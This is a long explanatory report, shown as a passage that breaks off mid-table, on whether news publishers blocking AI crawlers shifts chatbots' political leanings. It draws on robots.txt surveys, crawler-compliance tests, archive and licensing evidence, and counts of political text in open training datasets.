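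A tester needs a centre to measure from before calling an answer left-leaning. The compass test has a fixed origin, which nobody has shown to match public opinion in any country. American opinion is another possible standard, although a majority can be wrong on a question of fact. By that standard, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek were off-centre in arguing against the death penalty, which, as The Decoder notes, most Americans have supported for decades.

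The Post judged chatbots by whether their answers presented both sides. Gemini's nearly always did, while Grok took one side in 73% of its answers. Subtracting right-only answers from left-only answers hides this difference. On that measure both lean left by 7 points, because Grok's left-only and right-only answers mostly cancelled out.

Gemini's balance also has critics. It was the only model to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer territory. PSG Consulting and Innovating for the Public Good complain of "bothsides-ism", so they might count some of Gemini's 93% as failures. The Decoder objects to the whole exercise because right-leaning positions on some of the topics conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, and a model that supplied them for balance would be making facts relative.

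Hall responds by separating questions of value from questions of evidence. Hall argues that there is no correct answer on whether to abolish the death penalty, so a model should set out the competing considerations, but that it should give the conclusion where the evidence is overwhelming. This is sensible, but many political disputes are partly about whether a question is one of value or evidence. Hall also accepts that users may perceive a factual answer as biased, and told Harrison that neutrality is "not a panacea".

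### The case that blocking matters little

In January 2024 the technology magazine WIRED asked about the political effects of blocking, after a count suggested that most leading news outlets blocked AI crawlers while right-wing outlets allowed them. The replies are almost three years old but contain the main arguments that blocking hardly matters.

OpenAI said that any one sector, including news, makes up a tiny part of its training data. On this view, a model learns language and general knowledge from such a wide range of text that losing some newspapers has little effect. The argument has some support from open pre-training datasets, in which Ceron and colleagues classed an average of only 5.4% of documents as politically engaged.

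Blocking may remove a small share of a dataset but a large share of its political text. Suppose political text makes up 5% of a dataset, and news sites supply half of that text. If blocking removes half of the political news, the dataset shrinks by only 1.25% but loses a quarter of its political text. Nobody outside OpenAI can replace these hypothetical figures with real ones.

AI companies' licensing deals with publishers also suggest that news has some value to the companies. But some of the money may buy live access for search, or protection against lawsuits, so the deals don't prove that news improves a model's training.

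Jeremy Baum, an AI ethics researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), told WIRED that developers had collected plenty of text before the blocks began. Adding a line to robots.txt doesn't affect copies already on a company's servers. This argument was strongest in early 2024, when many of the blocks were only months old. It is weaker now because an archive from 2022 has no reporting on the 2024 election or anything since, though it can still preserve a newspaper's general outlook and style.

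Baum also pointed to human feedback in post-training, which can correct a tilt in the web text. Tam's comparison of two versions of Llama shows that post-training can have a large effect. Before post-training, the model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and called abortion access "a right, not a privilege". Afterwards, it described the Medicare proposal neutrally and listed arguments on both sides of the abortion debate. The model had learned from web text to write as a partisan of either side, and post-training stopped it from doing so unprompted.

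Even a short instruction can change a model's slant. When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall told models to take a neutral stance, users found the answers less biased and better. Grok's answers suggest that a developer can also change the slant on individual topics. They often leaned left, but on trans rights they were exclusively right-leaning and matched Elon Musk's position.

This is the best argument against the February report, but Tam found that post-training left the partisan patterns inside Llama intact, and thinks that cues about a user's politics could bring them out again. The argument is also awkward for AI companies to use. If post-training can override the web text, a developer whose chatbot leans left can't blame only the web, and AFPI's complaint about hidden design choices becomes more serious.

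The companies' later public statements on politics have focused more on their chatbots' answers than on blocking. Anthropic and OpenAI both published studies in late 2025 that presented their models as free of ideological bias. Hall considers the work careful but objects that each company used its own models as judges, and the models' ratings often differ from ordinary Americans'. In October 2026, both companies supported a shared opt-out signal. This may be because they can do without the text they would lose, but legal and political pressure could explain it equally well.

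### How the claims can all be true

Chatbots can lean left even if crawlable news leans right, because news is only part of their training data. For example, a training dataset might contain 100 units of political text. Crawlable news supplies 20 of them, 12 right-leaning and 8 left-leaning. Encyclopedias, academic papers, blogs and forums supply the other 80, 50 left-leaning and 30 right-leaning. The dataset as a whole is then 58% left-leaning, and a chatbot that followed it would lean left.

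Suppose blocking had kept out another 12 units of left-leaning news. Without blocking, left-leaning text would have made up 62.5% of the total. In this example, blocking has moved the dataset to the right, as PSG Consulting and Innovating for the Public Good contend, but the dataset still leans left. Post-training could then move the chatbot's answers either way. A chatbot's left lean therefore doesn't refute the claim about blocking, because nobody has seen how the same chatbot would have answered if every newspaper had allowed crawlers.

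The numbers are invented, and the real ones depend on questions of fact about which the three camps disagree or make different assumptions:

- Do left-leaning and reputable outlets block more than other outlets of similar size and business model? The February report's case depends on it. The conservative case doesn't, and OpenAI's reply was that it would make little difference.
- Does a block keep an outlet's journalism out of new datasets, or do old copies, licences and reposts on other sites supply it anyway?
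- How much of the political text in a dataset comes from news sites, and which way does the whole lean after filtering? The February report's sponsors expect blocking to push it right, while AFPI expects sources such as Wikipedia to push it left.
- How much of any lean in the web text survives post-training? The sponsors say that outsiders can't tell, and Baum's argument assumes that human feedback can outweigh it.
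- Do chatbots lean left in ordinary conversations, where users reveal their own politics, as much as they do in tests?

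## Whether reputable and left-leaning outlets really block more

Originality AI, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, ran a similar count for WIRED in January 2024, two years before PSG Consulting and Innovating for the Public Good announced their "first-of-its-kind" research. It found that more than 88% of 44 top American news sites blocked AI crawlers. None of nine right-leaning sites blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler.

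Nine sites is a small sample. If a quarter of all right-leaning sites had blocked GPTBot, nine picked at random would still all allow it about one time in thirteen. A month later, Press Gazette also found that Fox News, Breitbart, Newsmax, Zero Hedge and GB News were open to AI crawlers, as was the Daily Beast, which is not generally considered conservative.

Later studies by other researchers, with much larger samples, leave little doubt that reliable outlets block AI crawlers far more often than unreliable ones, and that right-leaning outlets rarely block them. These studies give less support to the idea that left-leaning outlets block the most. The February report was somewhat novel because it tracked 27 crawlers across outlets sorted by politics. Earlier studies had either sorted outlets by reliability alone or reported political differences for only a few crawlers.

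### Reliable and unreliable sites

In September 2024, NewsGuard, a company that scores news sites out of 100 for reliability, published *AI Chatbots Are Blocked by 67% of Top News Sites*. Brewster, Fishman and Glick (2024) checked the 500 news sites with the most reader engagement for rules against seven crawlers. Of the 414 high-scoring sites, 67% had rules against at least one crawler, compared with 37% of the 63 middling sites and 9% of the 23 low-scoring sites.

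That 9% is two sites. One, the liberal cable channel MSNBC, scored 49.5 and blocked all seven crawlers. The open low-scoring sites included Zero Hedge, a finance blog that promotes conspiracy theories, and Bipartisan Report, which NewsGuard criticises for hiding a liberal agenda. NewsGuard sells its ratings to AI companies, so it stands to gain if they worry about bad sources. But its scores are independent of MBFC's, so the pattern is less likely to be a product of MBFC's judgements.

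In October 2025, Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues released the largest comparison by reliability. They used MBFC's ratings to list 3,369 reputable sites and 710 misinformation sites. The reputable sites had high marks for facts and credibility, and MBFC had labelled them left-center, least biased, right-center or pro-science. The misinformation sites had low marks and a label of "questionable source" or "conspiracy-pseudoscience". The researchers fetched each site's robots.txt file from seven locations, in case the site responded differently by region, and searched the files for rules about 63 AI crawlers.

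Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones fully blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. About a quarter of the working misinformation sites had no valid file. If every site without a file is counted as open to AI crawlers, the figures fall to 58% and 7%, so the gap hardly changes.

The study also reports that reputable sites named an average of 15.5 AI crawlers and misinformation sites 0.77. The first average is hard to reconcile with the study's other findings that about 40% of reputable sites barred no AI crawler and only about a quarter barred more than ten. For the average to reach 15.5, that quarter would have to name roughly 48 crawlers each, close to the 54 barred by the strictest sites in the sample. The share of sites that block is therefore a safer measure than the number of crawlers they name. The three strictest sites,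 the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, its northwest edition and the Chattanooga Times Free Press, all belong to one newspaper chain, so their blocking may reflect a single decision.

Archived files show that 23% of reputable sites barred at least one AI crawler in September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot. That share reached 50% by January 2024 and nearly 60% by May 2025. Over the same twenty months, the share of misinformation sites barring at least one crawler rose from 4.6% to 9.2%.

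These findings concern reliability. The reputable group includes right-center newspapers, and the researchers did not sort the misinformation sites by politics. Their study therefore supports the February report's claim about accuracy but doesn't test its claim about left and right.

### Refusals that robots.txt does not show

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues also tested for active blocking, in which the server refuses a crawler's requests. They used the names of two Anthropic crawlers, ClaudeBot and Anthropic-AI, and a name of their own for comparison. Servers refused ClaudeBot at 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites, which is no real difference. They refused Anthropic-AI at 18.0% of reputable sites and 10.2% of misinformation sites.

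Nearly half of the reputable sites that refused both crawlers also barred both in robots.txt, compared with only one of the 56 misinformation sites that refused both. Many of the misinformation sites may have had a protection service that turned crawlers away by default, but a default block still prevents the crawler from collecting the page.

Robots.txt files therefore overstate the difference between the groups. In May 2025, 42.0% of reputable sites and 2.9% of misinformation sites barred ClaudeBot in robots.txt, a ratio of about 14 to 1. For a rough estimate of the overall difference, suppose that half of the reputable sites that refused ClaudeBot at the server also barred it in robots.txt, and that almost no misinformation site did both. Then about 54% of reputable sites and 28% of misinformation sites blocked ClaudeBot by at least one of these methods, a ratio of about 2 to 1.

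That estimate applies to one crawler, and the researchers didn't run the test for GPTBot or CCBot. Server refusals also start and stop as a security company changes its settings, whereas a rule in robots.txt usually stays until someone removes it.

### Left, right and centre

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, made the political comparison in two ways. They sorted 3,668 news outlets by MBFC's ratings and about 15,200 websites of all kinds by audience. The audience data came from earlier research that had matched half a million Twitter accounts to US voter records and noted the sites shared by registered Democrats and by registered Republicans. The table gives the share of each group that blocked GPTBot in September 2025.

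| Basis for sorting | Left | Neutral or balanced | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBFC's rating of the news outlet | 19.6% | 58.0% | 4.1% |
| Party of the people who shared the website | 7.3% | 18.5% | 7.0% |

By MBFC's ratings, left-leaning outlets barred GPTBot nearly five times as often as right-leaning ones, which fits the February report. But neutral outlets barred it three times as often as left-leaning ones, whereas the February report found the strictest rules among center-left outlets. MBFC has a separate "left-center" category, which includes the New York Times, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't say whether they counted such outlets as left-leaning or neutral. If they counted them as neutral, both studies may have found the strictest rules at the same mainstream newspapers.

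In the audience comparison, the difference between left and right disappears. One reason is that many of these websites don't publish news. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for pairs of words that were unusually common in each group's text. Sites with a strongly Democratic audience often paired "grants" with "NIH" and "student" with "Yale", while those with a strongly Republican audience paired "Jesus" with "God". Universities and churches want people to read what they publish and seldom sell it, so they have less reason than a newspaper to block crawlers.

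The MBFC comparison is better evidence about news outlets, but the February report's headline concerns the open web as a whole, and the audience comparison is closer to that. It suggests that blocking removes material from the middle and spares both ends about equally. However, the "balanced" group is broad enough to include sites whose audiences lean moderately towards one party, so it could hide a difference between moderately left and moderately right sites.

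Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's figures for reliability closely resemble their figures for politics. Among outlets with high factual ratings, 55.4% barred GPTBot, compared with 8.4% of those with mixed ratings and 3.7% of those with low ratings. Like the February press release, the paper doesn't separate the effect of reliability from that of politics.

The gap is also recent. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, 2.6% of websites with balanced audiences and 3.0% of those with partisan audiences blocked CCBot. The gap therefore comes from how the two groups responded to commercial AI rather than from an older habit of blocking crawlers.

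### Why outlets block or stay open

A robots.txt file lists a publisher's rules for crawlers but not the reasons for them. FT Strategies, the Financial Times' consultancy, warns that commercial, technical, editorial and legal decisions can all produce the same rule. The evidence about motives comes mostly from comparing outlets and from the few publishers that have explained their decisions.

Publishers say they block AI crawlers for financial reasons. BuzzStream's *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?* quotes Harry Clarkson-Bennett, who manages search strategy for the Telegraph, a conservative British newspaper, as saying that publishers block them "because there's almost no value exchange". Chatbots send publishers few readers, and most AI companies won't pay for the text. A newspaper that sells subscriptions or licences its archive has a lot of revenue to protect, and a public refusal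 may help it in negotiations or in court. The New York Times, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, blocks AI crawlers. A site that exists mainly to spread a point of view loses less by allowing them.

Several of Rupert Murdoch's titles lean right, yet in February 2024 Press Gazette found that all the Murdoch titles it checked except Fox News barred AI crawlers. Business model explains that split better than politics does, since newspapers sell their text while Fox earns most of its money from television. Ownership doesn't fully explain which outlets block crawlers either. Barry Diller, chairman of the media company IAC, had repeatedly called on AI companies to pay publishers, and IAC's People and Investopedia barred GPTBot, but its Daily Beast barred no AI crawlers.

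Blocking also varies by type of outlet. The Reuters Institute checked the 15 most widely used online news sources in each of ten countries at the end of 2023. It found that 57% of newspapers and magazines, 48% of broadcasters and 31% of outlets that began online blocked OpenAI's crawlers. Many prominent right-wing American sites, including Breitbart, the Daily Caller and the Daily Wire, began online. This could explain part of why they block less, but probably not all of it, because the gap between print and online-born outlets was 26 percentage points, about half the gap between neutral and right-leaning outlets in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's sample. Blocking also varied by country, from 79% of top sites in the United States to 20% in Mexico and Poland, so differences between countries can look political in a sample that mixes them.

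Larger sites may block AI crawlers more often because they have lawyers and technical staff. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 25.2% of the thousand most visited websites barred GPTBot, compared with 10.6% of the top million. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues checked whether popularity could explain their own result. They report that reputable and misinformation sites differ clearly in their blocking practices only outside roughly the 10,000 most popular websites. Of the 14 misinformation sites they inspected within that top 10,000, ten did not completely ban any AI crawler.

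They reasonably conclude that popularity alone doesn't determine a site's rules. But four of the 14 popular misinformation sites (29%) barred a crawler, about three times the rate for misinformation sites in general. Popularity therefore seems to matter, although 14 sites are too few to show how much. The check also leaves out other differences between the groups. A popular conspiracy site may have no legal department, no subscribers and no archive that anyone would pay for.

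Some outlets were open to AI crawlers by accident. When WIRED asked right-leaning publishers about their rules in 2024, the Daily Caller said that its openness was a mistake, and the Washington Examiner began blocking within 48 hours. Neither outlet had been trying to influence AI. Steinacker-Olsztyn said in Fast Company Middle East's *Misinformation sites have an open-door policy for AI scrapers* that reputable sites "keep well up-to-date" with AI developers' practices. In July 2024, for example, 26 reputable sites went from partly to completely blocking PerplexityBot, a month after news reports that it ignored robots.txt. However, a single chain could also have made this many identical changes in one month.

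Other outlets allow crawlers by choice. In a statement to WIRED, The Daily Wire presented its openness as deliberate. Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at the Reuters Institute, told Fast Company Middle East that it was no surprise that misinformation sites would want crawlers to visit, while traditional publishers have an incentive to block them. That is plausible, but most open sites have never explained why they allow crawlers.

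Publishers that block AI crawlers may also lose readers. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found that about 75% of top publishers had blocked them at some point from mid-2023 onward. They compared changes in traffic at publishers that blocked with changes at those that had not yet blocked or never did. Weekly visits fell by about 7% within six weeks of blocking. US household browsing data showed a similar but less certain fall, which suggests that the publishers lost some human readers as well as bots.

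It isn't clear why blocking would have this effect. Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mentioned the blocked publishers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them. But they acknowledge that chatbots sent publishers little traffic before May 2024, and six weeks is a short time for people to forget a brand. Some publishers did remove their blocks in 2024. If blocking does reduce visits, outlets of every political lean have a reason not to block, so the effect can explain the difference between left and right only if right-leaning outlets depend more on being widely seen.

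The evidence points more to business models and inattention than to a conservative plan to shape AI as the reasons right-leaning outlets block fewer AI crawlers. How long the gap lasts depends partly on the mix of reasons, because publishers that haven't thought to block crawlers can quickly start, while those that want to be in the training data will keep allowing them.

### Counts from 2026

Blocking among large publishers has continued to spread. BuzzStream, which sells public relations software, checked the 50 biggest news sites in each of the United States and Britain for rules against 11 AI crawlers, and Press Gazette published the results in January 2026. After duplicates were removed, 79% of the sites barred at least one training crawler. In Press Gazette's analysis of February 2024, 61 of 106 sites (58%) barred at least one AI crawler of any kind. BuzzStream found that CCBot was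 the most widely barred, at 75%, compared with 62% for GPTBot and 46% for Google-Extended. It also found that 81% of American sites and 77% of British ones barred training crawlers, but American sites barred Google-Extended twice as often.

FT Strategies examined the files of 70 large publishers on 14 July 2026 and found that 57 completely barred at least one AI crawler. Of the 70, 39 barred GPTBot, but only 16 barred OAI-SearchBot, which OpenAI uses for ChatGPT's search results. Many publishers now refuse to supply training data while trying to stay visible in chatbots' answers. FT Strategies picked the 70 to show a range of practices, so these proportions don't describe the whole industry.

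None of these surveys sorts publishers by politics, but the outlets they name give some idea of what right-leaning publishers have done. Fox News, GB News and the Drudge Report were all open to AI crawlers in February 2024 and still admitted all 11 crawlers in BuzzStream's count. So did Politico and the Independent, which are not right-wing outlets. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's figure of 4.1% for right-leaning outlets dates from September 2025, twenty months after WIRED's questions, so right-leaning outlets did not generally follow the Washington Examiner's quick change.

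Right-leaning newspapers with paying readers are the main exception, though surveys differ on which crawlers they block. Press Gazette listed the Wall Street Journal and the New York Post among the sites that barred every crawler BuzzStream checked, including three of OpenAI's. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti had found a few months earlier that both papers admitted OpenAI's crawlers and barred the others, and FT Strategies found the Journal open to OpenAI in July 2026. The papers' owner, News Corp, has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, which would explain the exemption. Either the Journal changed its rules twice in ten months or BuzzStream's count is wrong. The count is also in doubt because its published totals conflict. Press Gazette says that 34% of the top 50 sites, or 17 sites, barred everything, while BuzzStream gives 14% of a list of at most 100, or no more than 14 sites.

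Some right-leaning outlets have started selling content that crawlers used to take for free. Ponsford (2025) reports in *Meta signs raft of AI content licensing deals* that Fox News, the Daily Caller and the Washington Examiner were among the publishers that agreed in December 2025 to supply current news to Meta's AI assistant, along with CNN and USA Today. A month later, Anthony Katsur, who heads the advertising industry's technical standards body, IAB Tech Lab, told publishers that a market for their content would not form unless they first blocked crawlers. Fox News, however, had already made its deal with Meta and still allowed every crawler in BuzzStream's survey.

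## Whether blocking keeps journalism out of training data

PSG Consulting and Innovating for the Public Good assume that blocking crawlers keeps a site's text out of training data. A robots.txt rule seems to stop OpenAI, Anthropic and Common Crawl from gathering new pages for training, but it doesn't remove pages they gathered earlier, copies on other sites or text that publishers sell. Blocking therefore skews training data less than the share of sites that block crawlers suggests, although the effect grows as old archives go out of date.

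### Which crawlers obey

Liu and colleagues built two small websites whose robots.txt files disallowed AI crawlers, one with a blanket rule and the other by naming each crawler. From September 2024 to March 2025, they logged nine AI crawlers that visited without prompting. Seven complied with the rules, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, fetched robots.txt but downloaded the pages anyway. ChatGPT-User visited once without fetching the file, although it complied when the researchers asked ChatGPT to open the sites.

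TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI companies for access, reports many more violations. It found that 30% of AI bots' page requests in the last quarter of 2025 broke explicit robots.txt rules, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*.

Timing explains part of the difference. TollBit's figure was 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024, while Liu and colleagues were logging visits, and its *State of the Bots* (2025) reports 13.26% for the second quarter of 2025.

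TollBit told Digiday that training crawls fell by about 15% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while live page fetches for chatbot users rose by about 33%. ChatGPT-User, which makes these live fetches, took 42% of its pages from sites that had barred it. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) reports that on 9 December 2025 OpenAI dropped its promise that these fetches would comply with site blocks. TollBit counts every request for a disallowed page as a violation, whatever the bot's operator has promised. Many of the violations behind the 30% figure therefore come from live fetches and have little to do with training.

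Liu and colleagues also counted crawlers, whereas TollBit counts requests. Suppose ten crawlers visit a site that bars them all. Nine leave after reading robots.txt, and the tenth downloads a thousand pages. Then 90% of the crawlers obeyed, but every page request broke the rules.

Web logs from Duke University show how much a few busy bots can affect a count of requests. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tightened the rules on one university website every two weeks. In the final stage, when the whole site was closed to most bots, robots.txt was the only file GPTBot and ClaudeBot requested, but it accounted for just 4% of Applebot's requests and 3% of Bytespider's. Across the 36 sites in the study, Applebot, which Apple uses to index pages for Siri's answers, made almost a hundred times as many visits as GPTBot, so it would dominate any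 average based on requests. Liu and colleagues had found that Applebot obeyed robots.txt, which is a reason not to generalise from any single test.

Partial rules worked less well. When the Duke robots.txt file allowed one directory and blocked the rest, ClaudeBot requested only permitted pages, but about 70% of GPTBot's requests were for blocked ones. Kim and colleagues note that some bots reread robots.txt too rarely to detect a change, which may explain GPTBot's requests.

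TollBit sells publishers a paywall for bots, so it has a commercial interest in showing that robots.txt fails. Its figures could still be too low, because some AI tools now visit through ordinary-looking browsers and a site's logs record them as people. When an impostor uses a well-known crawler's name to get in, the figures overstate what that crawler's operator did.

AI companies can also buy text that somebody else has scraped. Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content* reports that the New York Times and a group of regional newspapers have accused Brave Software, which makes a web browser and a search engine, of selling scraped news to leading AI developers as training data. The allegation does not indicate how much text Brave allegedly sold. If such sales are common, they put some of the blocked journalism back into training data and reduce the skew.

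### Text from before the blocks

Common Crawl has been archiving the web since 2007, and most publishers that bar AI crawlers began doing so in 2023 or later. Some have tried to have their older articles removed from the archive. The New York Times asked Common Crawl to do so in July 2023, and later said in its lawsuit against OpenAI that the archive held at least 16 million unique records from its sites. In November 2023, Times spokesman Charlie Stadtlander said the paper was pleased that Common Crawl had complied.

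Two years later, Alex Reisner of The Atlantic found many Times articles still in the archive. Stadtlander then said the Times understood that Common Crawl had deleted most of the paper's content and was still working on the rest, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. Reisner also reported that Common Crawl had told another organisation that its removal was 50%, then 70%, then 80% complete, although the archive appeared not to have changed since 2016.

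In *Setting the Record Straight*, Common Crawl's director, Skrenta (2025), denied misleading anyone but confirmed the main technical point. Common Crawl can't edit its archive files after publication without breaking their integrity. When a publisher requests removal, Common Crawl leaves the pages out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools. Developers who download the archive files therefore still get the articles, even though a publisher searching for them may find none.

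Skrenta also says that CCBot does not log in to websites or go behind paywalls. Paywalled articles could still be in the archive, because some news sites send the full article to every visitor and rely on code in the reader's browser to hide it. A crawler that saves the page without running that code gets the whole text.

Southern (2026) reports in *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content* that Digital Content Next, a trade association for online publishers, sent Common Crawl a cease and desist letter demanding that it stop collecting their pages and remove protected material from its datasets. Even if Common Crawl agreed, developers would still have the copies they have already downloaded.

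Publishers have also begun to restrict the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library that preserves old web pages, from accessing their sites because they fear AI companies will take their articles from it. The New York Times, the Guardian and USA Today's publisher were among the first. By May 2026 more than 340 local American news sites were limiting its access, according to a Nieman Lab analysis quoted on Techdirt's *internet archive* page. Many of these sites belong to five large newspaper chains. The publishers' fear is plausible, but it isn't evidence that AI companies have taken articles from the archive.

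Articles published before an outlet began blocking can greatly reduce the skew. Suppose a developer trains on ten years of archived news ending in December 2026, every block began in September 2023 and all outlets published at a steady rate. The developer would still have two thirds of a blocked outlet's articles. At the February report's access rates of 40% for center-left outlets and 80% for far-right ones, blocking would reduce the ratio of center-left to far-right text by about 14%, compared with half if the access rates applied to all ten years. For the ten years ending in December 2030, the reduction would be about a third.

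These figures assume a complete archive and equal weight for old and new articles. A developer who wants a model to be accurate about recent events may give more weight to recent text, which would make the reduction larger.

### Copies on other sites

A robots.txt file applies only to the website that hosts it. When a news agency such as Reuters sells a story to newspapers, each newspaper decides whether crawlers may take the copy on its own site. The story can therefore enter a dataset if just one of those newspapers allows crawlers.

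Suppose five newspapers run the same story and each has a 60% chance of blocking a particular crawler. The chance that at least one copy is open to the crawler is 92% if the newspapers decide independently, but only 40% if they all belong to a chain with a single policy. Blocking should therefore remove a smaller share of agency reporting, which many newspapers carry, than of exclusive work such as a newspaper's own investigations, columns and local coverage.

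Other sites also quote and summarise exclusive reporting. The main facts of an investigation can reach a model this way, but without most of the original wording and with the second writer's emphasis. If a partisan site summarises a newspaper's report to attack it, the model is trained on the critic's account of the report. Quotations and summaries may therefore preserve a blocked outlet's facts better than its political outlook. The amount of text that enters training data this way is hard to measure, because a search for matching passages finds reprints but misses paraphrases.

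### What licences add

In July 2023 the Associated Press became the first news organisation to license its content to OpenAI. Two years later, TollBit counted almost 40 publishers with OpenAI deals and about 20 with Perplexity deals. The February report's figure of "approximately a dozen" major public agreements is therefore either a selection or an undercount.

Companies rarely publish the prices of these deals. The Wall Street Journal reported that its owner, News Corp, could receive more than $250 million over five years from its May 2024 deal with OpenAI. The same newspaper put the New York Times' 2025 agreement with Amazon at $20 million to $25 million a year. Reddit's deals with OpenAI and Google were reportedly worth about $60 million to $70 million each, according to Klonick and DiResta.

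Much of the content AI companies buy may be for live answers. Meta's December 2025 deals with Fox News, CNN and others cover current news for its assistant. In the second quarter of 2025, TollBit found that ChatGPT-User fetched 88% more per page from publishers with OpenAI deals than from those without. A contract can replace text that a block has kept out of a training dataset only if it also covers training.

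Licensing reduces the imbalance for the outlets that sign, because a licence gives a developer far more new text when the outlet has blocked the developer's crawlers. The February report's sponsors say that licensing doesn't correct the imbalance, because developers can often both crawl and license conservative text. Meta can do both with Fox News, but a licence adds little if it delivers the same articles as crawling.

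The deals also do not divide neatly along political lines. News Corp's Wall Street Journal and New York Post lean right and block many AI crawlers, so their articles, too, depend on licences to reach the companies they block. Licensing can also lead sites to let crawlers back in. Liu and colleagues noticed that some popular sites had dropped their rules against AI crawlers, and thought licensing deals were the likely reason.

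The sponsors' conclusion holds up better than their argument for it, because few outlets have licensed their work to AI companies. In the study by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, nearly 2,000 reputable sites barred at least one AI crawler. The 50 or so publications covered by the deals in the February report would be less than 3% of that number, although they include some of the largest. A licence also gives access only to the AI company that signs it, so The New York Times' agreement with Amazon does not add the newspaper's articles to Common Crawl or the open datasets built from it.

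### New reporting and live answers

If a newspaper has no licensing deal with an AI developer, a block most clearly affects exclusive reporting published after it began, because no earlier crawl contains that reporting and other sites carry only fragments of it. The effect on chatbots is slow, since it appears only when a developer trains a new model on newer text.

Blocking OpenAI's search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, changes ChatGPT's live answers in about 24 hours, according to PPC Land. The crawler finds the pages that ChatGPT cites when it searches the web. A site that blocks it will not appear in ChatGPT's search answers, except perhaps as a plain link. A newspaper can block GPTBot and still allow OAI-SearchBot, so it can refuse training without giving up ChatGPT's search users.

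This matters more for news than for most subjects. TollBit recorded almost five live fetches for every training request on national news sites in the second quarter of 2025. If reputable newspapers blocked search crawlers as often as they block training crawlers, people asking about current events would get answers from a narrower and less reliable set of outlets. Large publishers appear to be avoiding that, since FT Strategies found that far fewer of them blocked OpenAI's search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, than its training crawler, GPTBot.

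Google gives publishers less choice because its Google-Extended setting doesn't cover live answers. According to Digiday, publishers can keep their pages out of Gemini's live answers or the AI summaries in Google Search only by blocking the crawler that also puts those pages in Google's search results. Britain now requires Google to let websites opt out of its AI search features.

A block may not completely remove an outlet from live answers. ChatGPT-User may still open a page at a user's request, and the chatbot may have a stored copy. TollBit tested for stored copies in 2025 with a web page that displayed a new code every second. ChatGPT repeated an old code for about 30 minutes and Gemini for about 15, while Claude was still repeating its old code after 16 days.

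### What blocking costs publishers

Zhao and Berman found that visits to large newspapers fell 7% after the papers blocked AI crawlers. Of the 24 sites in their main sample that blocked these crawlers, 19 made no other change to robots.txt around the same time, so a change to their search rules is unlikely to explain the fall. The researchers also assigned false blocking dates at random and found no comparable decline.

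The loss may be temporary, and smaller publishers may not have one. After about 20 weeks, the estimate was still negative but no longer statistically significant. Publishers ranked 101st to 500th by traffic showed no sign of a loss. The margin of error for the US household data runs from a fall of about 14% to a rise of about 2%. All these results come from before Google introduced its AI summaries in May 2024, when far fewer people got their news from chatbots than do now.

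Several large publishers have nevertheless adopted stricter rules, refusing all AI bots except those on an approved list. The Atlantic did so in late 2025, the magazine publisher People Inc. in early 2026, and Reuters and Time in May 2026. When People Inc. stopped listing unwanted bots by name, the number it refused rose from about 2,100 to more than 30,000, according to Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*.

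Time allows about 70 bots, including some that keep its website running. Reuters decides which bots to allow by asking whether each one brings licensing income or readers, helps the site function or supports advertising. It uses robots.txt for its list, and admits that crawlers can ignore the file. Its executives want to make scraping harder and to encourage AI companies to negotiate. They say serving fewer bots has already cut costs.

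Reuters told Digiday that its traffic had not fallen, but only weeks had passed since the block. The company had also spent two years working out which bots it could block without losing revenue, and it still allows the one that fetches pages live for ChatGPT. Its experience therefore doesn't contradict Zhao and Berman, who suspect that publishers lost visits because chatbots mentioned them less.

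Smaller publishers may not be able to follow Reuters's example. Search Engine Journal's *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* points out that Reuters already had a newswire business and licensing deals, while a small newspaper could lose visibility in chatbots without any AI company offering to pay. If allowlists remain limited to large mainstream publishers, they will widen the gap in access between those publishers and fringe sites.

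Cloudflare's default settings could have the opposite effect. The company handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains. In July 2026 it announced that, from 15 September, it would block training crawlers and live-fetch bots on pages with advertising for domains new to its service, unless the owner changed the setting. That default applies to conspiracy sites as well as newspapers, and it takes effect even if the owner has never thought about AI crawlers. It does not apply to existing customers, which include most of the Cloudflare sites in the surveys of blocking.

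## What open training datasets contain, and whether models follow them

Access rates alone do not show which group of outlets supplies more text. For example, if 100 center-left outlets were 40% open to crawlers and 20 far-right outlets of the same size were 80% open, the center-left outlets would supply two and a half times as much text.

Counting the documents in a training dataset avoids this problem. The six open datasets that Ceron and colleagues examined contain between 1.7 and 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Experiments also provide good evidence that models pick up political leanings from their training text, although they used text far more lopsided than blocking could produce.

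### Six datasets, document by document

Ceron and colleagues drew random samples of about 500,000 documents from Dolma 3 and 200,000 from each of the other datasets, except for Olmo 3's preference data, which they used in full. They left out code, mathematics and documents that were not in English. Two mid-sized language models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, then labelled each remaining document left, right or neutral, based on its vocabulary, the policies it supported and the sides of an issue it covered. If one model labelled a document left or right and the other labelled it neutral, the left or right label counted. If one chose left and the other right, Gemma's label counted. The table gives the results in the September 2026 revision of the paper.

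| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left per right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pre-training Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Last part of Olmo 3's pre-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
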